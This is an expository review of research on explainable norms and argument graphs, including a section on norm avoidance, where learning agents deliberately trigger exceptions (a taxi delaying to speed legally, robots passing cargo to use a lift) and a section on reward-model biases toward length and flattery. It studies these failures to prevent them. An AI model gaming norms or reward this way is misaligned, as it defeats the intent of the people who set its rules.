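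The usual reply is that a person can understand one decision without reading the whole graph. A program can start from the argument for the decision, list its attackers, and show what defeats each of them. Liao, Pardo and colleagues point to methods that pick out a small group of arguments that is enough to justify the result. Alcaraz suggests having a language model conduct the conversation, while a formal record of the conversation lets someone check what the model has said.

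Selecting the arguments that apply to one trip gives a good answer to a patient who asks about that trip. It doesn't work well for an auditor who wants to know whether any combination of arguments would send the robot in ahead of a stretcher, because it leaves out arguments that apply only on other trips. She would have to query the graph by computer, much as she would any other program, and trust the result more than her own reading of the graph.

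### Keeping to a norm by escaping it

Even if the hospital's graph is small, its labels are accurate, and the robot always obeys the verdict, a visitor who has read the graph may be unable to predict what the robot will do. The graph shows what is permitted in each situation, but the robot can influence which situation it is in. For example, a robot carrying linen might collect a box of antibiotics it did not need to deliver, so that its load counted as urgent and it could take the faster lift.

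Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and the taxi did it during testing. In Taxi-B, waiting carried no penalty for the empty taxi, so it delayed going to its passenger until evening, when the exception for lateness allowed it to drive fast. It scored the maximum reward and committed no violations. The graph showed the speeding rule in full, but few readers would have guessed that the rule would make the taxi arrive later.

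Alcaraz also retells an example by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, based on the game Pac-Man. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, even though eating them earns extra reward. One exception, meant for emergencies, allows it to eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Pac-Man therefore has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts so that the exception applies.

The formal definition applies to any step in which the agent does what a norm forbids while an exception has suspended that norm. Such a step is acceptable in two cases:

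- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent had no way to reach its goal that complied with the norm.
- The exception arose while the agent was on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

Otherwise the step counts as norm avoidance. Read literally, the definition requires both conditions, but either one is enough in Alcaraz's test cases.

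The remedy is to give the agent more to keep track of. One addition is Q_D(s, a, n), an estimate of whether an action will lead to the suspension of norm n, where 0 means that it won't and −1 that it will. The agent is responsible for suspending the norm if it takes action a when some other action x was available with

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

The agent could have done something less likely to trigger the exception. Alcaraz then changes the order of the agent's priorities and tests three versions on six small problems.

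| Version | Order of priorities | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Avoid violations; avoid using exceptions it is responsible for; reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but reach goals and comply even with suspended norms before seeking reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but allow the use of exceptions that arose from pursuing a legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

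In one problem, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. A tram that only maximises reward waits at the stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds to make up the time. All three new versions leave on time. In another problem, a home energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best share of a common pool. Only Lex-O uses less by giving some energy to its neighbours and then uses the exception to buy cheap energy and store it. Alcaraz counts this as correct, but adds that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C instead. The perfect score therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about whether a generous act entitles the agent to the benefit.

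Alcaraz built the six problems around the factors in the definition, and all are tiny and involve no chance. According to the thesis, no existing method guarantees that norm avoidance won't occur. Agents might also cooperate to get around their norms. For example, one hospital robot might hand its antibiotics to another that wanted to use the lift, and each robot might look blameless on its own.

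Defenders of readable norms can fairly point out that people exploit loopholes too. Alcaraz mentions that dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks. A law against this would be unfair to people who simply wanted a dog, and people can lie about their reasons. Artificial agents have no such rights, so their designers are free to train the behaviour out of them. A readable graph also helps people find loopholes, because a reviewer can check which exceptions the machine could trigger by itself. She would probably notice the antibiotics, since the robot handles its own cargo. A stretcher is less worrying because the robot can't produce one, and a waiting stretcher only restricts what the robot may do.

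Alcaraz's remedy changes the agent's estimates and priorities but not the graph, so a visitor who reads the graph can't tell whether the robot has been trained not to exploit loopholes. The thesis suggests that future work should represent the agent's intentions in symbols. In the hospital, this could mean adding an argument that the robot collected the medicine only to use the lift. This argument would attack U and restore the prohibition. The program would then need evidence of the robot's purpose, which is hard to obtain from a table of expected rewards. The hospital could instead check its existing records to see whether a nurse had requested the delivery before the robot collected the medicine.

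## Learning an argument structure from recorded decisions

People who already knew the hospital's rule drew its graph of three arguments. A robot that learns from porters has only a log of their decisions, so a program has to work out which facts count as reasons and which reasons defeat which. Alcaraz does this with an algorithm called ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star). *An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* (Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc, 2025) first presented ARIA as a way to explain machines whose workings nobody can read. In the later thesis, it also supplies the arguments that stakeholders' avatars use in π-NoCCHIO.

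ARIA finds the exceptions to a norm but not the norm itself. The hospital would first need another method, or a person, to identify the patient lift as what ARIA should examine.

### From a log to a graph

Each record describes a situation and whether somebody took an action, such as using the patient lift, so it shows what porters did, not what they were allowed to do. If a porter with urgent medicine takes the service lift, ARIA counts the trip as evidence against the exception.

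ARIA first splits numerical attributes into intervals. It then turns each attribute-value pair, such as "load = urgent" or "stretcher = waiting", into an argument. It adds two more arguments, the target and λ. The target stands for the action, and the graph predicts the action whenever the target is in the grounded extension. The argument λ can attack only the target and works as a general reason against the action, so a fact that attacks λ counts in the action's favour.

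The program then searches for a graph that reproduces the decisions:

1. Start with the target alone, which predicts the action in every situation.
2. List the graphs that add one attack to the current graph and keep every argument connected to the target.
3. Give each of them a score, where lower is better.
4. Move to the graph with the lowest score among those not yet explored, and go back to step 2.
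5. Stop when a graph gets every record right or the search reaches its limit, and return the most accurate graph.

The score is

wrong predictions + attacks ÷ (number of arguments)²

Suppose the porters' log has 100 trips. On 96 of them the load was ordinary and the porter took the service lift. A stretcher was waiting on 12 of those 96 trips. On the other 4 trips the medicine was urgent, no stretcher was waiting, and the porter took the patient lift. There are six arguments: two values for the load, two for the stretcher, the target and λ. Each attack therefore adds 1/36, or about 0.03.

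| Attack on the target | Wrong predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96.00 |
| From "load = urgent" | 100 | 100.03 |
| From "stretcher = waiting" | 84 | 84.03 |
| From "stretcher = none" | 16 | 16.03 |
| From λ | 4 | 4.03 |
| From "load = ordinary" | 0 | 0.03 |

The last graph predicts all 100 trips correctly, so the search stops with the rule "take the patient lift unless the load is ordinary". Stretchers don't appear in it. Adding a second attack, from the waiting stretcher to the target, would change no prediction, because every porter who met a stretcher had an ordinary load, which was already enough to keep them out. The attack would only raise the score to 0.06, and ARIA abandons a graph if its latest attack makes no difference. The robot would therefore go in ahead of a stretcher whenever it had urgent medicine, although no porter had ever done so.

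The penalty has no other effect. It always stays below 1, so correcting a single wrong prediction improves a graph's score however many attacks that takes. If one careless porter took linen up in the patient lift on a Tuesday, and the log recorded the day, ARIA might add an exception for Tuesdays. Alcaraz and colleagues say that resistance to noise isn't very relevant to their purpose, since a machine usually makes the same decision in the same situation, but porters are less consistent. The thesis acknowledges that real records are noisy and may mix groups with different views of the same norm, which ARIA can't yet separate. If the day and night porters followed different rules, the hospital would get one graph that might describe neither shift.

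### The reasons for one decision

Alcaraz calls the finished graph the universal graph because it covers every situation. To explain a single decision, the program keeps only the target, λ and the arguments that match the facts, which together form the contextual graph. If each attribute has one value at a time, the contextual graph has at most two more arguments than there are attributes, so it stays small even if the universal graph is large.

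The program then extracts a set of arguments as the explanation. If the target is accepted, it uses DefBy, the accepted arguments that defend the target directly or indirectly. If the target is rejected, it uses NotDef, the direct and indirect attackers that the accepted arguments do not defend against. Both sets also include the target.

For a trip with linen, NotDef contains "load = ordinary", which explains well why the robot stayed out. For a trip with urgent medicine, DefBy contains only the target. Nothing attacks the target on that trip, so nothing has to defend it, and the explanation only restates that the robot took the patient lift. A graph in which λ attacked the target and "load = urgent" attacked λ would make identical predictions, and its explanation would mention the urgent load. ARIA does not choose that graph because it has two attacks instead of one.

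The thesis illustrates the method with a table of cars rated from unacceptable to very good. For one car rated very good, DefBy lists a medium price, a medium boot and at least five seats. Alcaraz takes this to mean that the rating depends mainly on the price, and on the luggage space if there are five or more seats. But the set only lists the features, without ranking them or making one conditional on another. It also omits the car's three doors, which would matter to a buyer comparing it with a four-seater, because with fewer seats, having three doors would have lost the car its rating.

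### Missing facts and support links

Some patterns depend on what is absent. For example, a staircase light with two switches might be on only when exactly one switch is up. ARIA can't represent this with ordinary arguments unless it duplicates some of them. A variant called n-ARIA therefore adds negative arguments, which appear when a fact is missing. Let A and B mean that the first and second switches, respectively, are up, and let C and D mean that the first and second, respectively, are not up. In the graph that Alcaraz and colleagues give for this pattern, λ attacks the target, A attacks λ, B attacks A, C attacks both B and λ, and D attacks C.

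With both switches up, B defeats A, so λ survives and the light is off. With only the second switch up, C defeats λ and the light is on. The thesis reprints the example without C's attack on λ or D's attack on C, so the light is wrongly off when only the second switch is up. One slip doesn't prove much, but someone who knows the notation very well made it in a graph with only four attacks.

n-ARIA usually took more than three times as long as ARIA and was no clearly better at predicting, so Alcaraz and colleagues advise against using it.

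The other variant, Bipolar, adds links by which one argument supports another. One accepted supporter is enough for an argument to be accepted, even if an accepted argument also attacks it. A designer should therefore be careful about letting a program decide where to put support links.

### Accuracy on votes, tumours and wine

Alcaraz tested the three versions on six public datasets and compared them with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard statistical classifier. The programs learned from 70% of each dataset and predicted the remaining 30%. ARIA and its variants stopped searching after 100 steps. The table gives average percentage accuracy over ten runs. The last two rows use ARIA's voting result for n-ARIA, which Alcaraz didn't run on that dataset.

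| Dataset | SVM | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Irises | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |
| Average | 89.5 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| Average without heart disease | 95.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 95.5 |

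The argument graphs score higher than the SVM overall only because of the heart-disease data. On those records the SVM did little better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so it may have been poorly set up for the task. Without those records, the SVM has the highest average, though Bipolar is close behind. The results support Alcaraz's claim that the graphs are competitive, but they can't establish which version is best.

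Bipolar's result on heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Alcaraz attributes its low average mainly to overfitting, because after a certain number of steps accuracy fell on the test records while the fit to the training records kept improving. One would expect overfitting from a score that favours correcting one more record, however many extra links that takes.

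The graphs in the 2025 tests were fairly small, averaging about 10 attacks for the votes and the breast-cancer data and 25 for heart disease, where Alcaraz and colleagues say that most rule-learning programs produce more than a hundred rules. A graph with 25 attacks is probably easier to take in than a hundred rules, but nobody tested this on readers. The flower and tumour data also don't record behaviour governed by norms. The tests show that ARIA can find patterns in a table, but not that it can recover a rule of conduct from the behaviour of people who follow it.

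### Whom the car should spare

A more relevant test uses the Moral Machine, a survey that asked people to choose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Alcaraz prepared 200 of these choices, each between two outcomes. Three attributes, one each for people, children and animals, record whether the second outcome hurts more of them than the first, fewer or the same number. Two others record whether those spared in each outcome were crossing legally. The target is "choose outcome 1".

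ARIA and Bipolar learned different graphs from these choices, and both predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. The thesis examines their explanations in two scenarios.

In the first scenario, outcome 1 spares two people who were crossing legally, and outcome 2 spares five who were crossing illegally. Both graphs give outcome 1, so five people die instead of two. ARIA's explanation says that the people spared were crossing legally and that the number of children is the same in both outcomes. Bipolar's explanation mentions only the legal crossing.

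Alcaraz interprets ARIA's explanation to mean that the law favoured the two, and that there was no difference in the number of children to change the decision. Such a difference could therefore have mattered. In Bipolar's graph, nothing can override legal crossing by the people spared in outcome 1. If the five had included children and the two had not, ARIA's graph might have produced a different decision, while Bipolar's would still have resulted in the five dying.

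The more rigid rule thus produces the shorter explanation. A reader who sees only "they were crossing legally" can't tell whether that fact decided the outcome only in this case or would have decided it whoever was on the road. Neither explanation mentions the three additional deaths. Alcaraz recognises part of the problem, noting that the explanations don't distinguish a fact that supports the target directly from one that defends it by attacking an objection.

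The second scenario is harder to follow because the thesis describes it in two incompatible ways. According to the text, outcome 2 saves two more children, but the table of facts gives "kids = more", which in the thesis's own coding means that outcome 2 *hurts* more children. The table also records that the people spared in outcome 2 were crossing legally. Both graphs yield outcome 2, and both explanations consist only of that last fact.

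If the table is right, the graphs selected the outcome in which more children die because the others had obeyed the law. If the text is right about the children, outcome 2 was also better for them and the choice was easy. The explanation would be the same in both cases, so a parent reading it would not learn whether favouring those who obeyed the law had conflicted with saving more children. The label "kids = more" contributes to the problem because it doesn't specify whether more children are hurt or saved.

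The identical accuracy of the two graphs is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Alcaraz held back 30% of the records for testing here too, 98.4% means one mistake in about 60 cases. Five attributes with three values each allow up to 3⁵ = 243 combinations, more than the whole dataset could cover. Two graphs can easily give the same results on 60 cases but differ on which reasons override which in the rest. The stretcher clause was left open for the same reason, because the records didn't settle it.

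### When the authors do the reading

Alcaraz's interpretations show that the explanations fit the graphs and that an expert can turn them into sensible sentences, but they can't show that anyone else would arrive at the same sentences. Alcaraz had the full graphs to hand, and the interpretation of the first scenario begins by granting that some facts, such as the number of people hurt, favoured the other outcome, a point that comes from the scenario and not the explanation. The thesis leaves an in-depth study of how intelligible the variants are to future work. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, find the same gap across the field and criticise its lack of user studies to support the presumed benefits of argumentation.

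The 2025 paper also gives its authors' reading of a program that had learned to play blackjack. They recorded the program's choices in 600 random positions and used ARIA to learn when it would stand, meaning take no more cards. They found the resulting graph fairly easy to interpret for anyone who knows the game. The program stands with 17 or more, and with 16 it draws another card if the dealer has 7, 8 or 10.

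Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that the 9 is missing from the graph because the records may not have included that position, in which case the gap doesn't show how the program would play it. A reader who took the graph literally would think that the program treats a 9 differently from an 8 or a 10. They also report that the program always draws when it holds an ace, because it can't go over 21. That would mean drawing even on an ace and a ten, which already make 21. Either the program plays that hand badly or the graph is wrong about it, and the paper doesn't report how often the program and the graph agree. It recommends running them side by side, because an explanation may be inaccurate wherever they differ.

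### Trading accuracy for size

In *Towards Argumentative Decision Graphs*, Dondio (2021) also builds a graph by adding arguments until they stop improving its predictions. Each argument links one fact to a conclusion, or has no conclusion if it serves only to attack other arguments. The graphs were less accurate than ordinary decision trees on all three datasets, though only slightly on the census data.

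| Dataset | Tree: accuracy | Tree: nodes, links | Graph: accuracy | Graph: nodes, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 82% | 28, 27 | 75% | 6, 7 |
| US census | 84% | 14, 13 | 83% | 21, 78 |
| Car prices | 94% | 20, 19 | 88% | 8, 11 |

On the bank data, the graph was small enough to fit on a card but lost seven points of accuracy. On the census data, it was nearly as accurate as the tree but needed six times as many links. Dondio suggests a stronger penalty for complexity, and describes a learner by Spieler, Potyka and Staab that balances accuracy against the number of connections. ARIA's score counts attacks only to break ties, so it never gives up accuracy for fewer connections.

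Dondio's graphs can also return "undecided" if the applicable arguments are in a conflict that the graph can't resolve, or "unknown" if no argument settles the case. A hospital could pass such cases to a person. Passing cases on wouldn't help with the stretcher, though, because an argument that urgent loads go in the patient lift would apply to that trip, and nothing in the log would lead the program to add an argument against it.

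*Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments* (Bei, Pomerenke and colleagues, 2022) compares two further methods. One uses case models, which the legal theorist Bart Verheij proposed. A case model is a set of possible cases ranked by likelihood, and an argument is presumptively valid if its conclusion holds in the most likely case where its premise holds. Suppose a model has two cases. In the likelier one, a person is innocent, and in the other, the person is guilty and there is evidence. Innocence then holds by default, and evidence defeats it. The other method, HeRO, builds an ordered list of arguments, adding at each step the one that improves accuracy the most.

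On legal examples, the case-model program found every argument in Verheij's papers and many others that were correct but often irrelevant. HeRO's lists were shorter and sometimes absurd. In the presumption of innocence example, HeRO concluded that, by default, a person is innocent and there is evidence, although evidence implies guilt. Bei and colleagues attribute this error to the records, which mention evidence only when there is some. A porters' log that mentioned stretchers only when one was waiting could mislead the hospital in the same way.

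They also tested both methods on house prices in Boston, with results that depended heavily on how they divided the prices into bands. If most houses fall into one band, a program can score well by always naming it. With two bands of roughly equal size, the case-model program got 83% of the test houses right and HeRO got 50%. The F1 score, which also takes account of how well a program does on each band, points the same way. A program that always names the commonest band, with a share p of the houses, has an accuracy of p and a weighted F1 of

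2p² ÷ (1 + p)

All of Bei and colleagues' results for HeRO on these data fit this formula. For example, an accuracy of 0.9118 goes with an F1 of 0.8697. HeRO therefore appears to have scored highly by always predicting the most common band, and its short lists of arguments explained nothing about prices. The decision trees' reported accuracy of up to 100% is also doubtful, because their scores on the training and test houses are identical to four decimal places, which would be surprising if the two sets were separate.

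De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2024) learn arguments from background knowledge as well as from positive and negative examples, so a ward sister's ruling on stretchers could be included from the start. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains existing classifiers by building graphs with both attacks and supports. It evaluates the graphs with semi-stable extensions, which leave as few arguments undecided as possible. A graph can have several of these extensions, so a reader may get more than one account of the same decision.

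*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) uses a case-based approach in which every recorded case becomes an argument, and exceptional cases attack the more ordinary cases they are exceptions to. A log of 1,000 trips would produce up to 1,000 arguments, far too many to read as one would read a rule. But each argument is a trip that took place, so the hospital could answer a patient by showing her the trips behind the decision. The log has no trip on which a porter with urgent medicine met a stretcher, and the hospital would have to admit this if she asked to see one.

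## Recovering written principles from preference data

The porters' log records what each porter was carrying and whether a stretcher was waiting, but the preference data used to train a language model usually contains only a prompt, two candidate answers and a label showing which one someone preferred. Researchers have tried to infer a short list of written principles from these choices, so that people can see what the model is learning to favour.

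### How a choice becomes a score

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual route. Developers write guidelines, crowdworkers interpret them as they choose between answers, and the choices train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a single score. For every recorded pair, training lowers

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

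where σ converts the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more, the reward model gives an 88% probability to the choice the person made. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model can learn to reward length, even if no guideline mentioned it.

Some of the choices may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A list of principles that explained the original verdicts would partly explain noise.

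### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards, from the judgements to the list. They look for the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(original choices, choices a language model makes when it follows c)

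Their program has five steps:

1. Generate. A language model reads one pair of answers at a time, along with the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Cluster. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. Remove duplicates. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Test. A language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
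5. Filter. The program drops principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs or that hinder reconstruction. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect choices and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on invented choices that followed three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Given only 30 pairs, the program often recovered principles close to these rules.

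Real choices make a harder test, because a modern language model's choices already match many human preferences without a list. Findeis and colleagues therefore took AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements about how well models follow instructions, and reversed every choice. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with a list recovered from 65 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, so a list's success depended on which model used it.

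The method can reveal unintended habits. A principle favouring overly long answers matched about 57% of the relevant choices in two other collections, Chatbot Arena (where the public votes on answers) and PRISM (where people from many countries discuss contested topics with models). Findeis and colleagues warn that such a match doesn't show why people chose as they did. For example, an annotator who liked thorough answers would make much the same choices as one who liked long answers.

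### Two readers, three principles

Suppose the hospital also runs an assistant that answers patients' questions, and recovers three principles from the staff's choices between draft answers. A patient asks whether she can eat before tomorrow's scan, but doesn't say which scan it is. Answer A tells her she can eat until midnight. Answer B tells her that some scans require an empty stomach, so she should check her letter or ring the ward.

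| Principle | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| Prefer the more specific answer | A |
| Prefer the shorter answer | A |
| Prefer the answer that claims no more than the assistant knows | B |

Two readers who agree on every row of this table can still choose different answers. One picks A because it wins two rows to one, while the other picks B because a baseless claim about a medical procedure seems more important than style. The list gives no order of priority, so both readers have followed it. A patient who had read all three principles still couldn't predict which answer she would get.

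Counting also makes the result depend on how the list divides up the staff's reasons. If the list also contained "prefer the more direct answer", A would win by three to one, although the staff's reasons would be the same as before. Removing duplicates can therefore change which answer wins. When Findeis and colleagues left that step out, the results got worse on two datasets and better on two others. They suspect that repeating a principle helps when a model tends not to follow it.

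### Testing the list and its reader together

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how often this matters in practice by separating three jobs. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator applies each principle to each pair and records A, B or "not applicable". An executor combines these votes, or the principles themselves, into a verdict. The executor is usually a language model that reads the whole list of principles and picks an answer, so nobody can see how it resolved conflicts between them.

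Clifford and colleagues compared this kind of judge with four open procedures. The first is a majority vote. The second is a priority vote, in which the applicable principle with the best record on the training data decides alone. The other two are a decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many trees. The comparison covered 18 combinations of three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six language models, with 30 principles in each list.

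They also tested a refinement called ICAI+, which tries each candidate principle on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. For borderline principles, it gives the discoverer cases where the principle succeeded and failed, and prompts it to write a better version. The table gives the average percentage of unseen human choices that each executor reconstructed, where guessing would score 50%.

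| Executor | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 73% of the pairs, compared with the roughly 53% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. They still disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, despite using the same list. ICAI+ raised their agreement to 78% and almost closed the gap in accuracy. This is the most useful result for anyone who has to explain a decision, because a patient can check a count of votes but not how a language model interpreted 30 sentences.

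A list that reconstructs 65% of choices still gets about one in three wrong, and the judge might have predicted some of the 65% correctly without the list. On the unreversed AlpacaEval choices, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o did about as well without a list as with one.

### Principles that hardly ever apply

Clifford and colleagues measure each principle's coverage, the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those pairs on which it favours the answer people chose. A principle can have high accuracy because its coverage is low. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two out of 520, and had an accuracy of 100%. On new pairs, the average accuracy of the principles fell from 88% to 59%.

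The original method's 10% threshold would have removed many of these principles. Clifford and colleagues instead built their lists by adding, at each step, the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training data, so their comparison probably makes the original method look narrower than it is. When they ranked principles by correct minus incorrect votes instead, ICAI+ still led by about three points under majority vote.

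Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions. One favours answers that follow numerical limits exactly, "unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements". Such a principle is close to a defeasible norm with its exception written in. Written exceptions help when a principle has a known weakness, but they don't settle what to do when two separate principles conflict.

Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that an original principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. ICAI+ only raised this to 73%. But when the same model applied the same original principle again, it agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement would remain even if every model interpreted the words the same way. The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement, because they told the annotator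 to be decisive and to pick the better fit when uncertain, so it had to choose an answer even when the two were nearly tied.

Two lists of principles can also reconstruct choices about equally well and have little in common. On PRISM, a list from DeepSeek's model reconstructed 65.7% of the choices and one from GPT-4o-mini reconstructed 66.0%. The principles in the first list were for responses that understood the user's concern and paid attention to relationships, while those in the second were for responses that invited the user to say more and gave practical advice about cash flow. An organisation that wanted to present its model as caring could publish the first list, and its accuracy would give nobody a reason to object.

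### Features with weights

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first find features that distinguish the answers and then use a language model to label them. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, then expresses each difference as a combination of about 4 out of 32 features. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and writes a short label for it, such as "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues keep the label only if it helps another model predict where the feature appears.

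A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Each feature has a weight and the weights are added together, so the result includes a way to combine the features, which a bare list of principles lacks. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance.

Some annotators had written down their reasons, which the method did not use. According to a language-model judge, 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features are related to people's reasons, though 40% of the explanations matched no active feature.

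The weights can easily mislead a reader who takes them as values. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. It would be wrong to describe the norm as "people here dislike talk of the environment", but a reward model might learn exactly that.

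Movva and colleagues can also use the method to check, before anyone pays for annotations, which preferences a dataset cannot reveal. If both answers always take the same position on an issue, choosing between them cannot express a preference about it, just as no porter's trip could settle the rule about urgent medicine and stretchers.

Datasets also contradict each other. Annotators in a widely used collection from Anthropic preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, while on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Developers often mix such datasets, and a single list of principles for the mixture could hide the conflict. After finding the problem, Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 LMArena choices in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46% on a safety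 test, up from 9%.

### Reading the reward model itself

Principles that explain every choice in a set of preference data may still not fully describe a model trained on it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from two families of language model. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. In an earlier pair from a single developer, the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, while the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest. The models trained on identical data differed in ways that the data does not explain, so a list of principles recovered from it would miss those differences.

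The question about the greatest thing comes from the 2025 study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues. They used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Some of the models have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens. The models' scores differed greatly, and some models gave very low scores to words for groups such as Black people and Jews. Movva and colleagues doubt that results from one-token answers carry over to ordinary requests.

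Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, work with full answers. One language model suggests features that high-scoring answers share, another rewrites answers to add a feature and change little else, and the reward model scores both versions. The search keeps features that raise the score but that a language-model judge rates poorly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, gave higher scores to answers about politics when these had triple spaces between words. It also rewarded invented details about events that never happened.

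The same model gave lists a bonus of 2.3 points in answers to how-to questions and almost none across a broad mixture of prompts, so "This model rewards lists" would be wrong for most conversations. Some faults are more general. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models.

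He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, for example because the higher-scoring answer broke a procedure into ordered steps. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it cited to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. In the fully trained versions, only 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests, although the explanations predicted which answer the reward model scored higher in 82% to 92% of cases. An explanation can evidently predict a verdict well without identifying what produced it, as with the night-time explanation of the hospital robot. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but readers still can't assume that a plausible explanation is the real one.

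Another approach is to build the explanation into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the score a weighted sum of features:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here z is how strongly a feature is present in the answer and w is its weight. The model computes exactly this sum, and an engineer can change a preference by changing one weight. But GPT-4o writes the labels afterwards, from examples, and they can be vague. It described one feature as covering scientific calculations, programming and stories with a technical theme. The larger version has 65,536 features and uses up to 192 of them for one answer, so nobody could recite the reasons for a score, even though every term is available.

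### Would an argument graph settle the conflicts?

An argument graph records which arguments override others, so it would settle the question about the scan. The hospital would add attacks from the argument about unfounded claims to the arguments about length and specificity, so B would win however many points of style favoured A. A patient could see this priority and object to it.

The closest tests so far, the priority vote and the decision tree, both reconstructed fewer choices than a simple majority vote. With ICAI+ principles, the differences are only about two points, which is within the margins of error. Ranking principles by past accuracy is also a crude way to decide which should prevail, and an argument graph can make a priority depend on the situation. Still, the results suggest that people often weigh many small considerations, which is hard to express as one reason defeating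 another.

Clifford and colleagues prove part of this for decision trees. A tree that reproduces a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points. For 29 principles that is 16,384, while a fixed order of priority needs only 59. An argument graph can count the votes more compactly if it has extra arguments for intermediate totals, but people would not recognise those arguments as reasons.

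A program would also struggle to learn the priorities from the record. Thirty principles form 435 pairs, and for each pair the program needs cases in which the two principles conflict. In the AlpacaEval run with the narrow principles, each principle applied to 7% of comparisons on average. If two such principles were unrelated, both would apply to about 0.5% of the training data, or two or three comparisons, and they might agree in all of them. Broader principles overlap far more often, but their wording tends to be the most open to interpretation.

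The robot's graph works because a sensor or an order form can show whether the load is urgent. Whether an answer is "specific" or "claims too much" is a matter of judgement, so a graph for text needs an annotator to decide which arguments apply and which answer each one favours. If two models agree on each of these votes 72% of the time, and a verdict depends on three independent votes, they would agree on all three only about 38% of the time. The reasoning from votes to verdict would be exact, but the votes would still vary with the model used as annotator.

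Designers could restrict the graph to facts that a program can check, such as word counts, headings or the presence of a telephone number. Every reader would then get the same verdict, but the graph could not assess whether an answer is true, kind or relevant. Even the 32 features that Movva and colleagues found, many of which need judgement to recognise, achieved only two thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance.

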